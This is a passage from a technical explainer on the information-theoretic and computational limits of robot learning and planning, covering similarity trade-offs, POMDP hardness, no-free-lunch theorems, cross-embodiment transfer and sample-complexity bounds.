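Both formulas follow from counting cases. In the identification test, the wrong item also lies within ε of the probe with probability b. The model then guesses, so it fails b/2 of the time. In the generalization test, exactly one item lies within ε with probability 2b(1 − b), and that item is always the closer one. Otherwise the model guesses and is right half the time. If some regions of the space are more crowded than others, b varies from probe to probe, and generalization accuracy falls further, by the variance of b.

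With n items to choose from, the probability of correct identification is (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb). For large n this is about 1/(nb), so doubling the number of items halves the success rate.

| Share treated as alike (b) | Generalization, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

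Generalization is best when b is 0.5. A robot with that setting would pick the right object out of ten only 20% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

Nurisso and colleagues call the trade-off universal because it does not depend on what kind of items the model compares, though it does depend on the step-shaped similarity function. When they instead arrange the items in a circle and let similarity fall steadily to zero with distance, generalization at b = 0.5 rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and identification from 0.75 to 0.85.

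The rule for choosing an item matters even more. In the version with steadily falling similarity, each item is more similar to itself than to any other, so a model that always chose the most similar item would identify every item correctly. Increasing ε would then help the model generalize without making it misidentify items, and the trade-off would disappear unless noise blurred the similarities.

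A robot can sometimes escape the trade-off by looking again, depending on what changes between looks. With the step function, a second look from the same place gives the same answer, because two items within ε of each other remain indistinguishable. If similarity falls gradually and the model chooses at random, the robot can repeat the choice and take the most frequent answer. It can also move closer, so that a scratch too small to affect the first image is obvious in the second. The formulas apply to one comparison with a fixed representation, so they do not limit every policy.

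Experiments support parts of the theory. Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network to compare 50 points on a circle. At first it improved at both identification and generalization. Then identification kept improving while generalization declined, roughly along the curve for steadily falling similarity. They also trained a larger image network on photographs of birds, to recognise species and to judge which of two species was more closely related to a third. Giving more weight to judging relatedness made the network worse at recognising species. That fits the theory, but a network with two competing goals might show the same pattern for other reasons.

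The tests on larger models examined only generalization. Three language models chose which of two people was born closer to a given year, and they did worse when that year was far from both birth dates. Two vision-language models chose which of four black shapes was nearest to a red cross, and their accuracy dropped beyond a certain distance. These results show that the models compare distant things poorly, but the tests didn't examine whether better generalization makes identification worse, or whether identification falls as 1/n. The theory also leaves out representations built from parts. A robot that represents "the blue mug with the chipped handle" as a combination of features may tell far more objects apart.

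### How many digits robot models need

Computers also store numbers with finite precision, which can matter a great deal for long predictions. Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers to fit GraphCast's starting states to more than 14 days of weather, because longer periods required ever finer adjustments. Robots that observe their surroundings often can use much less precise numbers.

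Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) varied the number of bits used to store each parameter of *OpenVLA*, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. With 16 bits, the model succeeded in 71.3% of 80 trials on a real robot arm. With 4 bits, it succeeded in 71.9% and used 7 gigabytes of memory instead of 16.8. With 8 bits, it succeeded in only 58.1%, which the researchers attributed to delay rather than lost precision. The 8-bit version ran more slowly on their processor, at 1.2 actions a second, while the robot's training data had 5 actions a second.

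OpenVLA also represents actions coarsely, dividing the range of each movement into 256 levels, or 8 bits. If the arm can move up to 5 centimetres in either direction in one step, each level covers about 0.4 millimetres. Rounding errors of that size rarely matter when the next camera image shows where the hand ended up, but they could matter for a task such as threading a needle.

Dividing every action into levels causes trouble at high speeds. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) point out in *FAST* that when a robot takes 50 actions a second, each action is almost the same as the last, so a model learning to predict the next action can do well in training by copying the previous one while learning little about the task. They instead describe a whole second of movement as a sum of smooth waves and round off the small ones. For a two-armed robot folding a shirt, this reduces the number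 of symbols per second from 700 to about 53. Although the encoding discards fine detail, models trained with it learned dexterous tasks that models using the step-by-step encoding failed to learn.

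## Does the difficulty of computing good plans limit robots?

Even a robot with sharp sensors, quick reactions and enough memory has to work out which actions lead to success, and the number of possible plans grows very fast with the length of the task. Computer scientists have proved that several kinds of robot planning are among the hardest problems they study. Unlike most of the limits described so far, these results apply to the programs that search for a policy, so a very good policy may exist that no program can find in a reasonable time.

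### How hard planning can be

A partially observable decision problem lists the possible states, actions and sensor readings of a task. It also gives the probability of each next state, the probability of each reading and the reward for each step. The horizon is the number of steps. Planning means finding the policy with the highest expected reward when the robot already knows all of this.

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the problem's description. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, though the time needed may grow much faster. Each class contains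 the one before it, and the results below rely on the widely held but unproved belief that the three differ. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem there. If a problem is undecidable, no program answers every case correctly, even with unlimited time and memory.

Planning can be hard even when the robot knows exactly where every obstacle is. *Lower bounds for motion planning* (LaValle, 2020) describes a 1979 proof by Reif about moving a robot from one position to another without collisions. The robot consists of any finite number of flat-sided bodies linked by ball joints, and the obstacles are also flat-sided. Reif showed that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Canny later showed that it belongs to PSPACE, so it is PSPACE-complete. Reif's proof uses a strange robot with many dangling parts, which must move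 through a system of tunnels in a way that imitates the steps of a computer.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied planning when actions have uncertain results. If the robot always sees the true state, the problem is in P. With a finite horizon, finding the best open-loop policy is NP-complete if the robot has no sensor, and planning is PSPACE-complete if its sensor only partly reveals the state. They also showed that an optimal policy most likely has no efficient implementation on board the robot, even with unlimited computing beforehand.

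Planning is even harder for tasks with no fixed end. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) considered robots that have only probabilistic information about the state and an infinite or indefinite horizon. They proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy scores above a given threshold. When later rewards count as much as early ones, no algorithm can always approximate the best score either.

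Approximation doesn't help in the worst case with a finite horizon either. For several versions of the problem, efficient programs are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a fixed amount or a fixed factor of the best one, according to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

### Why a hard problem has easy cases

All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a program that is fast and correct on every task of a given kind. A single family of contrived tasks, such as Reif's tunnels, is enough to prove them. The results don't show that a typical task is hard, or how long any particular task takes.

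The lava problem described earlier, in which a robot must reach a goal along a row of five positions, shows how large the gap can be. The robot takes five steps, and its sensor has five possible readings. There are 5 possible histories after one reading, 25 after two and so on, for a total of 3,905. A policy specifies left or right for each one, so there are 2³⁹⁰⁵ policies, a number with 1,176 digits. The solver that Majumdar and colleagues used found the best one in about 20 seconds.

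A planner can work backward from the last step instead of comparing whole policies. It finds the better action after each possible history, then uses those results to choose the action at the step before. There are 55,555 histories of actions and readings to consider, with two possible actions after each. If the robot could see its true position, about 250 multiplications would be enough.

The number of histories still grows tenfold with each extra step, and at 20 steps it would exceed 5 × 10¹⁹. Planning researchers call this the curse of history. One remedy is to replace the history with a belief, the probability of each state given everything seen so far, because two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action. But the number of possible beliefs also grows with the number of states. If a planner rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 1,001 possible beliefs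 about five positions and about 63 billion about fifty. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

Some of the quantities that the proofs allow to grow are also fixed in a real robot. Reif's result depends on letting the number of joints grow, and for any fixed number of joints, motion planning is in P. LaValle warns against relying on this, since one could fix the number of dimensions at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and "prove" that every useful problem is easy, even though the running time would still be far too long to be practical.

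Similarly, undecidability arises only with an unlimited horizon. A robot that makes ten decisions a second on a one-hour battery makes 36,000 decisions, and a finite task is always decidable, though solving it may be infeasible in practice. If each reward counts 1% less than the one a step earlier, all the rewards after step 459 together are worth less than 1% of the maximum total. A planner can then ignore those later steps and still get an approximate answer, so the result on approximation applies only when later rewards keep their full value.

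### Better sensors make planning easier

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's simpler hard cases give the robot no information about the hidden state. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) studied the case where every reading is at least somewhat informative. (A POMDP is a partially observable decision problem.) They require that when two beliefs about the state differ, the predicted readings differ by at least γ times as much. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of ½. The lava robot's sensor is of this type, and has a γ of ½ when it is right 60% of the time.

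With such a sensor, a robot soon corrects a wrong initial belief, whatever its dynamics. For a γ of ½ and five states, the theorem guarantees that the expected error in the belief falls below 0.01 within 97 steps. The planner can therefore ignore older readings, which reduces the running time from exponential to quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Golowich and colleagues also showed that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, no algorithm can do much better.

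Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, obtained a similar running time from a weaker condition. They assume only that some rule for guessing the state from a single reading is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is 0.6, the chance that five guesses in a row are wrong is at most 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The planner doesn't know which guess was right, but it can summarize the history by keeping a probability for each possibility. A program can calculate the best ρ for a sensor efficiently, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

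The condition covers a robot in a building with three identical corridors, where guessing among the three gives a ρ of ⅓. The condition is much less useful in a kitchen where ten objects may each be in any of ten closed cupboards. A single image can't reveal which of the 10¹⁰ possible arrangements is the actual one, so ρ is tiny and the guaranteed running time is enormous.

Even quasipolynomial time can be far too long. For a problem of size n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10³⁰ steps. That is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still take about 30,000 years. These theorems help explain why planning is often easier than the worst case, but they don't provide software for a household robot.

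### How robots manage without the best plan

Most robots plan without a guarantee that the plan is optimal. LaValle writes that accepting weaker guarantees has led to many efficient algorithms for motion planning. A sampling-based planner picks arm positions at random, discards those that collide with something, connects neighbouring positions with short moves and searches the resulting network for a route. If a path with some clearance exists, the chance of finding one approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, but the planner may never establish that there is no path when none exists.

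If one random attempt in a hundred finds a path, the chance of still having none after 500 attempts is 0.7%. That chance depends on the share of possible paths that work, not on the total number of possible paths. A narrow gap is difficult for such a planner because it makes that share very small.

Some tasks have a structure that makes search unnecessary. The cart has infinitely many possible pushes at every moment. But for small leans, with Gaussian noise and a penalty on squared errors, the optimal push is a weighted sum of the robot's estimates of the four state variables. The computer works out the weights once and then needs only four multiplications per push.

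Replanning helps with longer tasks. A robot can plan a few steps ahead, take the first step, look again and make a new plan. It then doesn't have to prepare responses to histories that never occur. In one run of the lava problem, the robot meets only five of the 3,905 possible histories. But if a robot plans as though its current best guess were certain, its plans won't include looking behind a door just to find out what is there.

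Learned policies move most of the computing to training. A vision-language-action model may train for weeks on many processors and then choose an action in a fraction of a second. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result about computing beforehand implies that, for the hardest tasks, no amount of training can produce a small, fast network that encodes an optimal policy. A network can still do well on the tasks it is given, because it doesn't have to be optimal or handle Reif's tunnels.

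### Putting a price on deliberation

When the best plan takes too much computation to find, a robot must settle how much effort to spend on finding a better one. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, point out that the usual theory of optimal policies ignores the processing a policy requires, although a simple robot may do better with a policy that needs little processing and is good enough. They weigh the reward a robot can still expect against the information it will need to choose its remaining actions.

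For a single decision, *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) gives the quantity that the robot should maximize. With information in bits, it is

expected reward − λ × D(p‖p₀)

where p₀ is the default policy that the robot would follow without thinking, p is the policy it adopts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. λ is the price of one bit, in units of reward. The best p gives each action a probability proportional to p₀ × 2^(U/λ), where U is the action's reward.

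Suppose a delivery robot takes a corridor 80% of the time by default and a lift 20% of the time. Today the corridor is blocked, so taking it gives a reward of 0, while taking the lift gives 1. With a penalty of 0.5 per bit of difference from the default, the weights are 0.8 × 1 for the corridor and 0.2 × 4 for the lift. They are equal, so the robot should take the lift half the time. This policy differs from the default by 0.32 bits, so the penalty is 0.16, which reduces the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.34. Always taking the lift would differ by 2.32 bits, and the penalty of 1.16 would exceed the reward of 1.

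| Price per bit | Chance of taking the lift | Information used | Options examined, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.28 bits | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.32 bits | 2.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.07 bits | 1.7 |
| Very high | 20% | 0 bits | 1 |

The last column comes from a search procedure in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015). The robot draws options at random from its default policy and accepts the first one that passes a test. The test is stricter when the price per bit is lower. At a price of 0.5, the robot always accepts the lift and accepts the corridor a quarter of the time. The price therefore stands for whatever makes it harder to examine another option, such as limited time, energy or memory.

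Ortega and colleagues simulated this search with a million options. Each increase in searching improved the choice by less than the one before. The result doesn't depend on the number of options, provided the mix of good and bad ones stays the same. As with the sampling-based planner, a robot looking for an option in the best thousandth needs about a thousand draws, whether the number of options is a million or has 1,176 digits.

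The theory doesn't measure how hard it is to evaluate an option. For simplicity, Ortega and colleagues assume that each evaluation takes a constant number of steps. Choosing between two routes that are equally likely by default never uses more than 1 bit, even if working out which one is open means solving a PSPACE-complete puzzle. An engineer has to decide how much weight to give each bit relative to utility, and this weight will differ between tasks and processors. The formula gives the best trade-off for that weight, not an upper limit that applies to all policies.

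### What extra computing buys

Most vision-language-action models run once for each action or chunk of actions and use the result. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues that this increases the risk of errors in tasks that need high precision. An alternative is to generate several candidates and choose the best, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

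*RoboMonkey* (2025) reports that in four different robot models, the more actions the researchers sampled, the closer the best one came to the recorded correct action. But they assumed a perfect judge that always picks the closest action. Extra samples can never hurt with such a judge, and a real robot can't use one because it doesn't have access to the correct action.

*RoVer* (2025) uses a trained network as the judge. On a long series of tasks, adding the judge raised one robot model's success rate from 41.5% to 48.7% and another's from 50.0% to 59.2%. The robot's sensors stayed the same, so they can't have been what limited the original policies to lower scores. More candidates generally helped, but they sometimes worsened the results for a third model, which produced short chunks of actions while the judge scored single steps.

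The extra computing also takes time. Processing the camera image once and reusing the result cut the delay for ten candidates from 414 to 93 milliseconds. At about 6 milliseconds per candidate, a hundred take 0.6 seconds and a thousand take nearly 6 seconds. A robot about to grasp a cup on a table could wait 0.6 seconds, but a robot catching a ball could not.

The method in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) does some of this work before the robot starts moving, when delay matters less. It rewords the instruction in several ways and samples several actions for each wording. Increasing both worked better than increasing either one alone. As the title suggests, improving the verifier can help more than training the policy further.

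The effect of model size is harder to isolate. *RoboMonkey* says the link between a model's action error and the computing used to train it is well documented, but that computing depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. In the tests by Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman described earlier, larger and better-trained policies coped better with infrequent sensor readings. A larger model can also respond more slowly, so a gain on recorded data may shrink when the robot must act in real time.

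### Is there a computing wall?

Tileubay (2026) argues in *The edge AI wall* that embodied AI faces a mathematical barrier that faster processors cannot overcome. A robot with A options at each of L steps has A^L possible plans. Ten options and 20 steps give 10²⁰ plans, which Tileubay considers too many for conventional computers to handle. Real robots have far more than ten options at each step because their movements are continuous.

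The formula counts plans correctly, but the number of plans is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a good one. If it were a good measure, the cart could never balance its pole, because it has infinitely many options at every step. The lava problem has vastly more than 10²⁰ policies, and an ordinary solver finished it in seconds. Exponential growth in the number of plans makes planning infeasible for a robot that has to examine every plan, but few robots try to do that.

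Tileubay's remedy is a program that prunes the search. In simulations it made the search space 8 to 11 times smaller, which allows about one extra step of planning when there are ten options per step. If robots had to search all A^L plans, such a small saving would hardly matter. But in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, a related controller cut near-collisions from an average of 27 to 2.2, largely by putting safety first and reaching the goal more slowly. This suggests that the robot had needed a more cautious policy more than a deeper search.

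Tileubay has a stronger case about onboard computers, which have limited power and cooling. These limits depend on the hardware, and *RoVer*'s results suggest that some robots would do better if they could check more candidates in the same time. Faster chips and better judges could therefore help these robots without new mathematics.

Planning remains hard when many objects block one another or are hidden. LaValle gives the example of sliding rectangular crates around a crowded warehouse, which is PSPACE-hard even though every crate is visible. A very capable AI would face the same worst cases as any other planner. But a warehouse owner can make most routes easy to find by leaving the aisles clear, though this uses up floor space.

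## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general-purpose robot?

The hardness results for planning assume that the robot already knows how its task works. A robot that has to learn this faces another set of impossibility results, the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Taken at face value, this seems to rule out a single robot that can cook, weld and fold laundry.

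### What the theorems state

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, dealt with supervised learning, in which a program learns from inputs paired with the right answers and then predicts the answers for new inputs. He showed that any two learning algorithms have the same error rate on inputs that were not in the training data, when each prediction is scored as right or wrong and the rate is averaged over all possible rules connecting inputs to answers, with equal weight for every rule. For yes-no questions that rate is 50%.

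The theorem applies even to absurd algorithms. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the data and keeps the method that predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts it worst, yet the two do equally well on average over all possible rules.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, in which a program tries options one at a time and learns only the score of each. For any two algorithms a and b that never repeat an option,

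Σ P(scores | f, m, a) = Σ P(scores | f, m, b)

Here f assigns a score to each option, the sums run over every possible f, and P is the probability of seeing a particular series of scores in the first m tries. A program that always moves towards higher scores therefore finds high scores no faster, on average, than one that always moves towards lower scores.

### A proof with three objects

Suppose a robot must predict which of three objects (a mug, a bottle and a bag) it can lift with a grasp from above. The answer for each object is yes or no, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules. The robot tries the mug and the bottle and lifts both. Only two of the rules fit these results, and they disagree about the bag.

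| Remaining rule | Mug | Bottle | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |

A learner that predicts "yes" for the bag is right under rule A and wrong under rule B, and the reverse is true for one that predicts "no". If both rules are equally likely, each learner is right half the time, and so is one that tosses a coin. The same reasoning applies whatever happened with the mug and the bottle, so every learner is right half the time over all eight rules, and the first two grasps provide 0 bits of mutual information about the third.

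The search theorem works the same way. Suppose the robot only needs to find one object it can lift. In three of the eight rules only one object works, and averaged over those three rules, any search order takes two tries. In three others two objects work, and any order takes 1⅓ tries on average. Igel and Toussaint give the general formula in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. With N options, of which n are good, the average is (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries.

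### Where the argument against a general-purpose robot fails

The argument from the no-free-lunch theorems is that a general-purpose robot needs a learning method that does well on every task, but any method that beats guessing on some tasks must do worse than guessing on others. Each kind of task would therefore need its own specialised method.

This conclusion depends on giving every possible rule equal weight, and nearly all possible rules have no pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible series of 1,000 yes-no answers but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ programs of 900 bits or less, so fewer than 2 series in 10³⁰ can be compressed by 10% or more. In a typical world with rules chosen this way, moving a mug by a millimetre would have an even chance of changing whether a grasp works, however often the robot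 had practised.

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that assuming equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude that Wolpert has not justified the assumption.

The argument also leaves out the robot's ability to recognise its task. Rules A and B conflict only because nothing the robot has observed distinguishes them. A robot can usually see whether it is at a sink or a welding bench. If it uses a different method at each, being good at washing dishes does not make it worse at welding.

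The scoring method also matters. Algorithms do differ on average when the penalty is the squared error, according to the abstract of a 1995 working paper by Wolpert. If the unknown answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25, while one that predicts 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 0.5. This exception is relevant to robots because they often predict numbers such as positions and forces, but the advantage in this example comes from guessing cautiously, not from learning.

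### When one search method can beat another

A sharper theorem for search shows that, when every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the options in any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set.

With three objects, the set "only the mug works, only the bottle works, only the bag works" is closed. If the bag never works, only two of these rules remain, and the set is no longer closed. A robot that tries the bag last needs 1.5 tries on average, while one that tries it first needs 2.5. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight rules are closed. With ten objects, 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ sets are closed.

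The rarity of these closed sets does not settle the matter, because real tasks are not sets chosen at random. Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives a stronger argument, based on limits to steepness. Suppose a walking robot is looking for the highest foothold on rough ground, where heights vary by up to 20 centimetres but points a centimetre apart never differ by more than 5. Shuffling the heights could put the highest point right beside the lowest, which would break the 5-centimetre limit. The set of possible grounds is therefore not closed under shuffling, so some search methods are better than others.

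When some problems are more likely than others, all algorithms likewise perform equally only if every shuffled version of a problem is exactly as likely as the original. Smooth ground, for example, would have to be no more common than any scrambled version of it.

None of this shows which algorithm is better, or by how much. But *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that searching near good options can beat searching blindly if neighbouring options tend to have similar quality.

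### How much structure do real problems share?

A general-purpose learner needs a pattern within each task and something in common between different tasks. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that tasks do have something in common, because real data tend to be simple and neural networks are biased towards simple explanations.

Trained networks can compress the answers in many real datasets. If a network predicts the answers well, a file containing the network and corrections for its errors can be much shorter than a list of the answers. This worked for image collections and for most of the tables tested, but it would almost never work for random answers.

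They also rearranged tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relationship. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex number sequences. Even untrained models with random parameters gave higher probabilities to simpler sequences.

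Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can pick the right algorithm for each task, so a person doesn't have to supply that specialisation. Picking one of 100 million designs takes only 27 bits of information. If the program picks the design that scores best on 20,000 test examples, there is a more than 99% chance that the score is within 3.4 percentage points of the design's true accuracy.

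These experiments involved images, tables and sequences, not robots. They show that very different datasets can suit the same learner, but not that a robot's tasks are simple enough to learn in a reasonable time.

### What remains of the theorems

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the equal weights are a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems, and knowing that this distribution is uneven is not enough to identify which algorithm matches it. Wolpert also objects that earlier attempts to refute the theorems using algorithmic information theory, the study of Kolmogorov complexity, simply assume a particular distribution.

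The same objection applies to any argument from simplicity, including the one Goldblum and colleagues make. But they support their assumption with measurements, and an engineer doesn't need to prove that it holds in every logically possible world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker theorem that doesn't require equal weights. Any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so every such algorithm has built-in assumptions. They suggest treating many standard algorithms as having two inputs, the data and a model that states the assumptions, and judging how well each algorithm does given its model.

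A general-purpose robot therefore needs assumptions that hold across the tasks people will give it, and all those tasks take place in the same physical world.

### Assumptions that physics supplies

| Assumption | Example | How it can enter a robot's software or training |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | Pushing a cup doesn't move another cup across the room | Networks that examine small patches of an image |
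| Smoothness | Moving the hand by a millimetre usually changes the result only a little | Penalties for abrupt changes in predictions |
| Symmetry | A grasp that works here also works a metre to the left | The same parameters for every part of an image, or shifted copies of training images |
| Conserved quantities | A pole swinging without friction keeps the same total energy | Networks that learn a formula for the energy and derive the motion from it |
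| Objects that persist | A mug is still there when a box hides it | Memory of earlier images, training on video |

Such assumptions can greatly reduce what a robot has to learn. Suppose it has to decide whether a given point in a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels lies on an edge. An arbitrary rule needs a separate answer for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰ bits. If the answer depends only on the 3 by 3 patch around the point, 512 bits are enough. The image contains 64 such patches, so a separate rule for each would take 32,768 bits, but if the same rule works everywhere, 512 bits are enough for all of them.

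Each assumption has exceptions. Gravity breaks the symmetry between up and down, so a robot can't carry a full cup upside down. Smoothness fails when a glass survives one squeeze but shatters under a slightly harder one. Goldblum and colleagues therefore recommend replacing rigid constraints with preferences that data can override. They cite evidence that transformers, the flexible networks behind most large models, can learn to respect symmetries better than networks with the symmetries built in.

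A robot can also learn these regularities from training data, because every recording of a real robot reflects the laws of physics. The number of recordings it needs is the sample complexity.

### One model, many bodies

If the world had no shared structure, data from one robot would be useless to another. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an early test of this using the Open X-Embodiment collection of data from 22 robots. RT-1-X, a model trained on the pooled data, beat the original methods in four of five settings where data were scarce, but where data were plentiful it did not beat a model trained for the particular robot.

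*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later model that transferred skills between three robots. One of them, a humanoid, performed tasks that had been recorded only on other robots. The benefit of this transfer depended on how much data the receiving robot already had.

*π0.7* (2026) reports a harder test of a newer model from Physical Intelligence. The model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert human operators who also had not folded shirts with these arms before. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better than the smaller robot's angled grip.

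Its success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, but 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or pairings of task and robot. Those figures may overstate how well it generalises, because the developers could not be sure which tasks were new to it. In one test, the model managed to put a sweet potato in an air fryer only with step-by-step coaching. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a training video in which a different robot opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside.

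In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across far more bodies, training one policy in simulation on about 800,000 randomly generated robot arms. The policy receives the position and axis of every joint as seen from each camera, so it doesn't have to infer the arm's structure. In 2,000 tests where both the arm and the room were new, it succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the best competing method and 17.8% for π0.5.

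A generalist policy can outperform specialists on the robot they were trained for. OmniAct's policy succeeded 69.1% of the time on a simulated Franka arm it had not been trained on, compared with 63.0% for the best model trained on that arm. On a real arm that was also new to it, the policy completed 13 of 20 trials. A model trained for that type of arm completed 7 of 20, though 20 trials each are too few to be sure of the difference.

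General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results after five attempts. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Astra succeeded 41.1% of the time, compared with 64.7% for their policy on the same kinds of task. With twice as many steps, Astra's success rate rose to 54.8%.

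Transfer is weaker when bodies differ more or the data are poor:

- **Data from another robot.** In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), 400 demonstrations of clearing a table with one type of arm helped a different type, but less than data from the second arm itself.
- **Hands.** *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that π0 performed inconsistently, and generally poorly, across different robot hands. Translating every hand's movements into a shared code improved the results.
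- **Appearance.** *Cloak* (2026) identifies the changed look of the gripper as the main obstacle to transfer, and hides the gripper from the model's vision to overcome it.
- **Walking.** *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared joint training on many robots with separate training for each. With expert recordings, the two worked equally well. When most recordings showed poor performance, joint training helped several four-legged robots but made two humanoids much worse.

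The humanoids' losses came from the data and the training method, since they disappeared when the recordings were good. They only resemble the trade-off in the no-free-lunch theorems. OmniAct did not test the hardest transfers, because its robots were all arms with grippers, and none had legs or a five-fingered hand.

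## How much experience does a robot need to learn a task?

Assumptions about physics reduce what a robot has to learn, but they rarely remove the need for practice. A robot with a general model of how drawers work may still have to learn that a particular drawer sticks. Information theory sets a minimum on the number of trials or observations the robot needs, whatever learning method it uses.

### Bits needed and bits per trial

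Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe the standard way to derive such a minimum. Choose M equally likely versions of a task that require different behaviour. A robot that does well in every version must have worked out which one it faces, and this takes about log₂ M bits. Fano's inequality, a form of which gave the earlier ceilings for sensors, makes this precise:

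probability of picking the wrong version ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

where I is the information, in bits, that all the trials together give about the version. If no trial can supply more than C bits, n trials supply at most nC, even if the robot chooses each trial in the light of earlier ones. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it therefore needs

n ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ M − 1)/C

Suppose the centre of mass of a sealed box could be in any of 1,024 places, so finding it takes 10 bits of information. Each test lift shows which way the box tips, but the robot misreads the result 11% of the time, so a lift supplies at most 0.5 bits. To find the right place 90% of the time, the robot needs at least (0.9 × 10 − 1)/0.5 = 16 lifts. If it has handled similar boxes and can narrow the possibilities to 64 places before it starts, the minimum falls to 9 lifts.

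Trials that nearly always fail supply much less information. Suppose a robot must find which of 1,024 keys opens a lock. The first key has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working, so the result provides only 0.011 bits. The formula gives a minimum of 716 tries, but the true number is 921. A robot rewarded only for completing a whole task faces a similar problem, which is one reason to start with demonstrations.

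The minimum holds for every learning method, but the experience a robot actually needs can be far greater. When M is 2, the right side of Fano's inequality is never positive, so the inequality gives no minimum. Scarlett and Cevher call choosing the versions something of an art, because the versions must be similar enough to be hard to tell apart but different enough to require different answers.

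### Can three frames of video reveal the laws of physics?

In the story "That Alien Message", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. The blogger titotal quotes and examines this passage.

Three frames from the 640 by 480 camera described earlier contain about 7 million bits, far more than the few thousand needed to write down a page of equations. The amount of data is therefore no obstacle, but most of the bits in the frames describe things like the colour of the apple and the wall behind it.

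Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and locates the apple to within 0.2 millimetres. Three positions then give the apple's acceleration with an error of about 0.44 m/s². If the viewer initially considered all values between 0 and 20 m/s² equally likely, this measurement provides at most 3.7 bits of information.

The frames contain far less information about whether Newton or Einstein was right. Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction to gravity is roughly one part in a billion. An apple dropped at the first frame falls 2.2 centimetres by the third, so the two theories' predictions differ by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. With 0.2 millimetres of camera noise, the frames provide about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ bits for distinguishing the theories.

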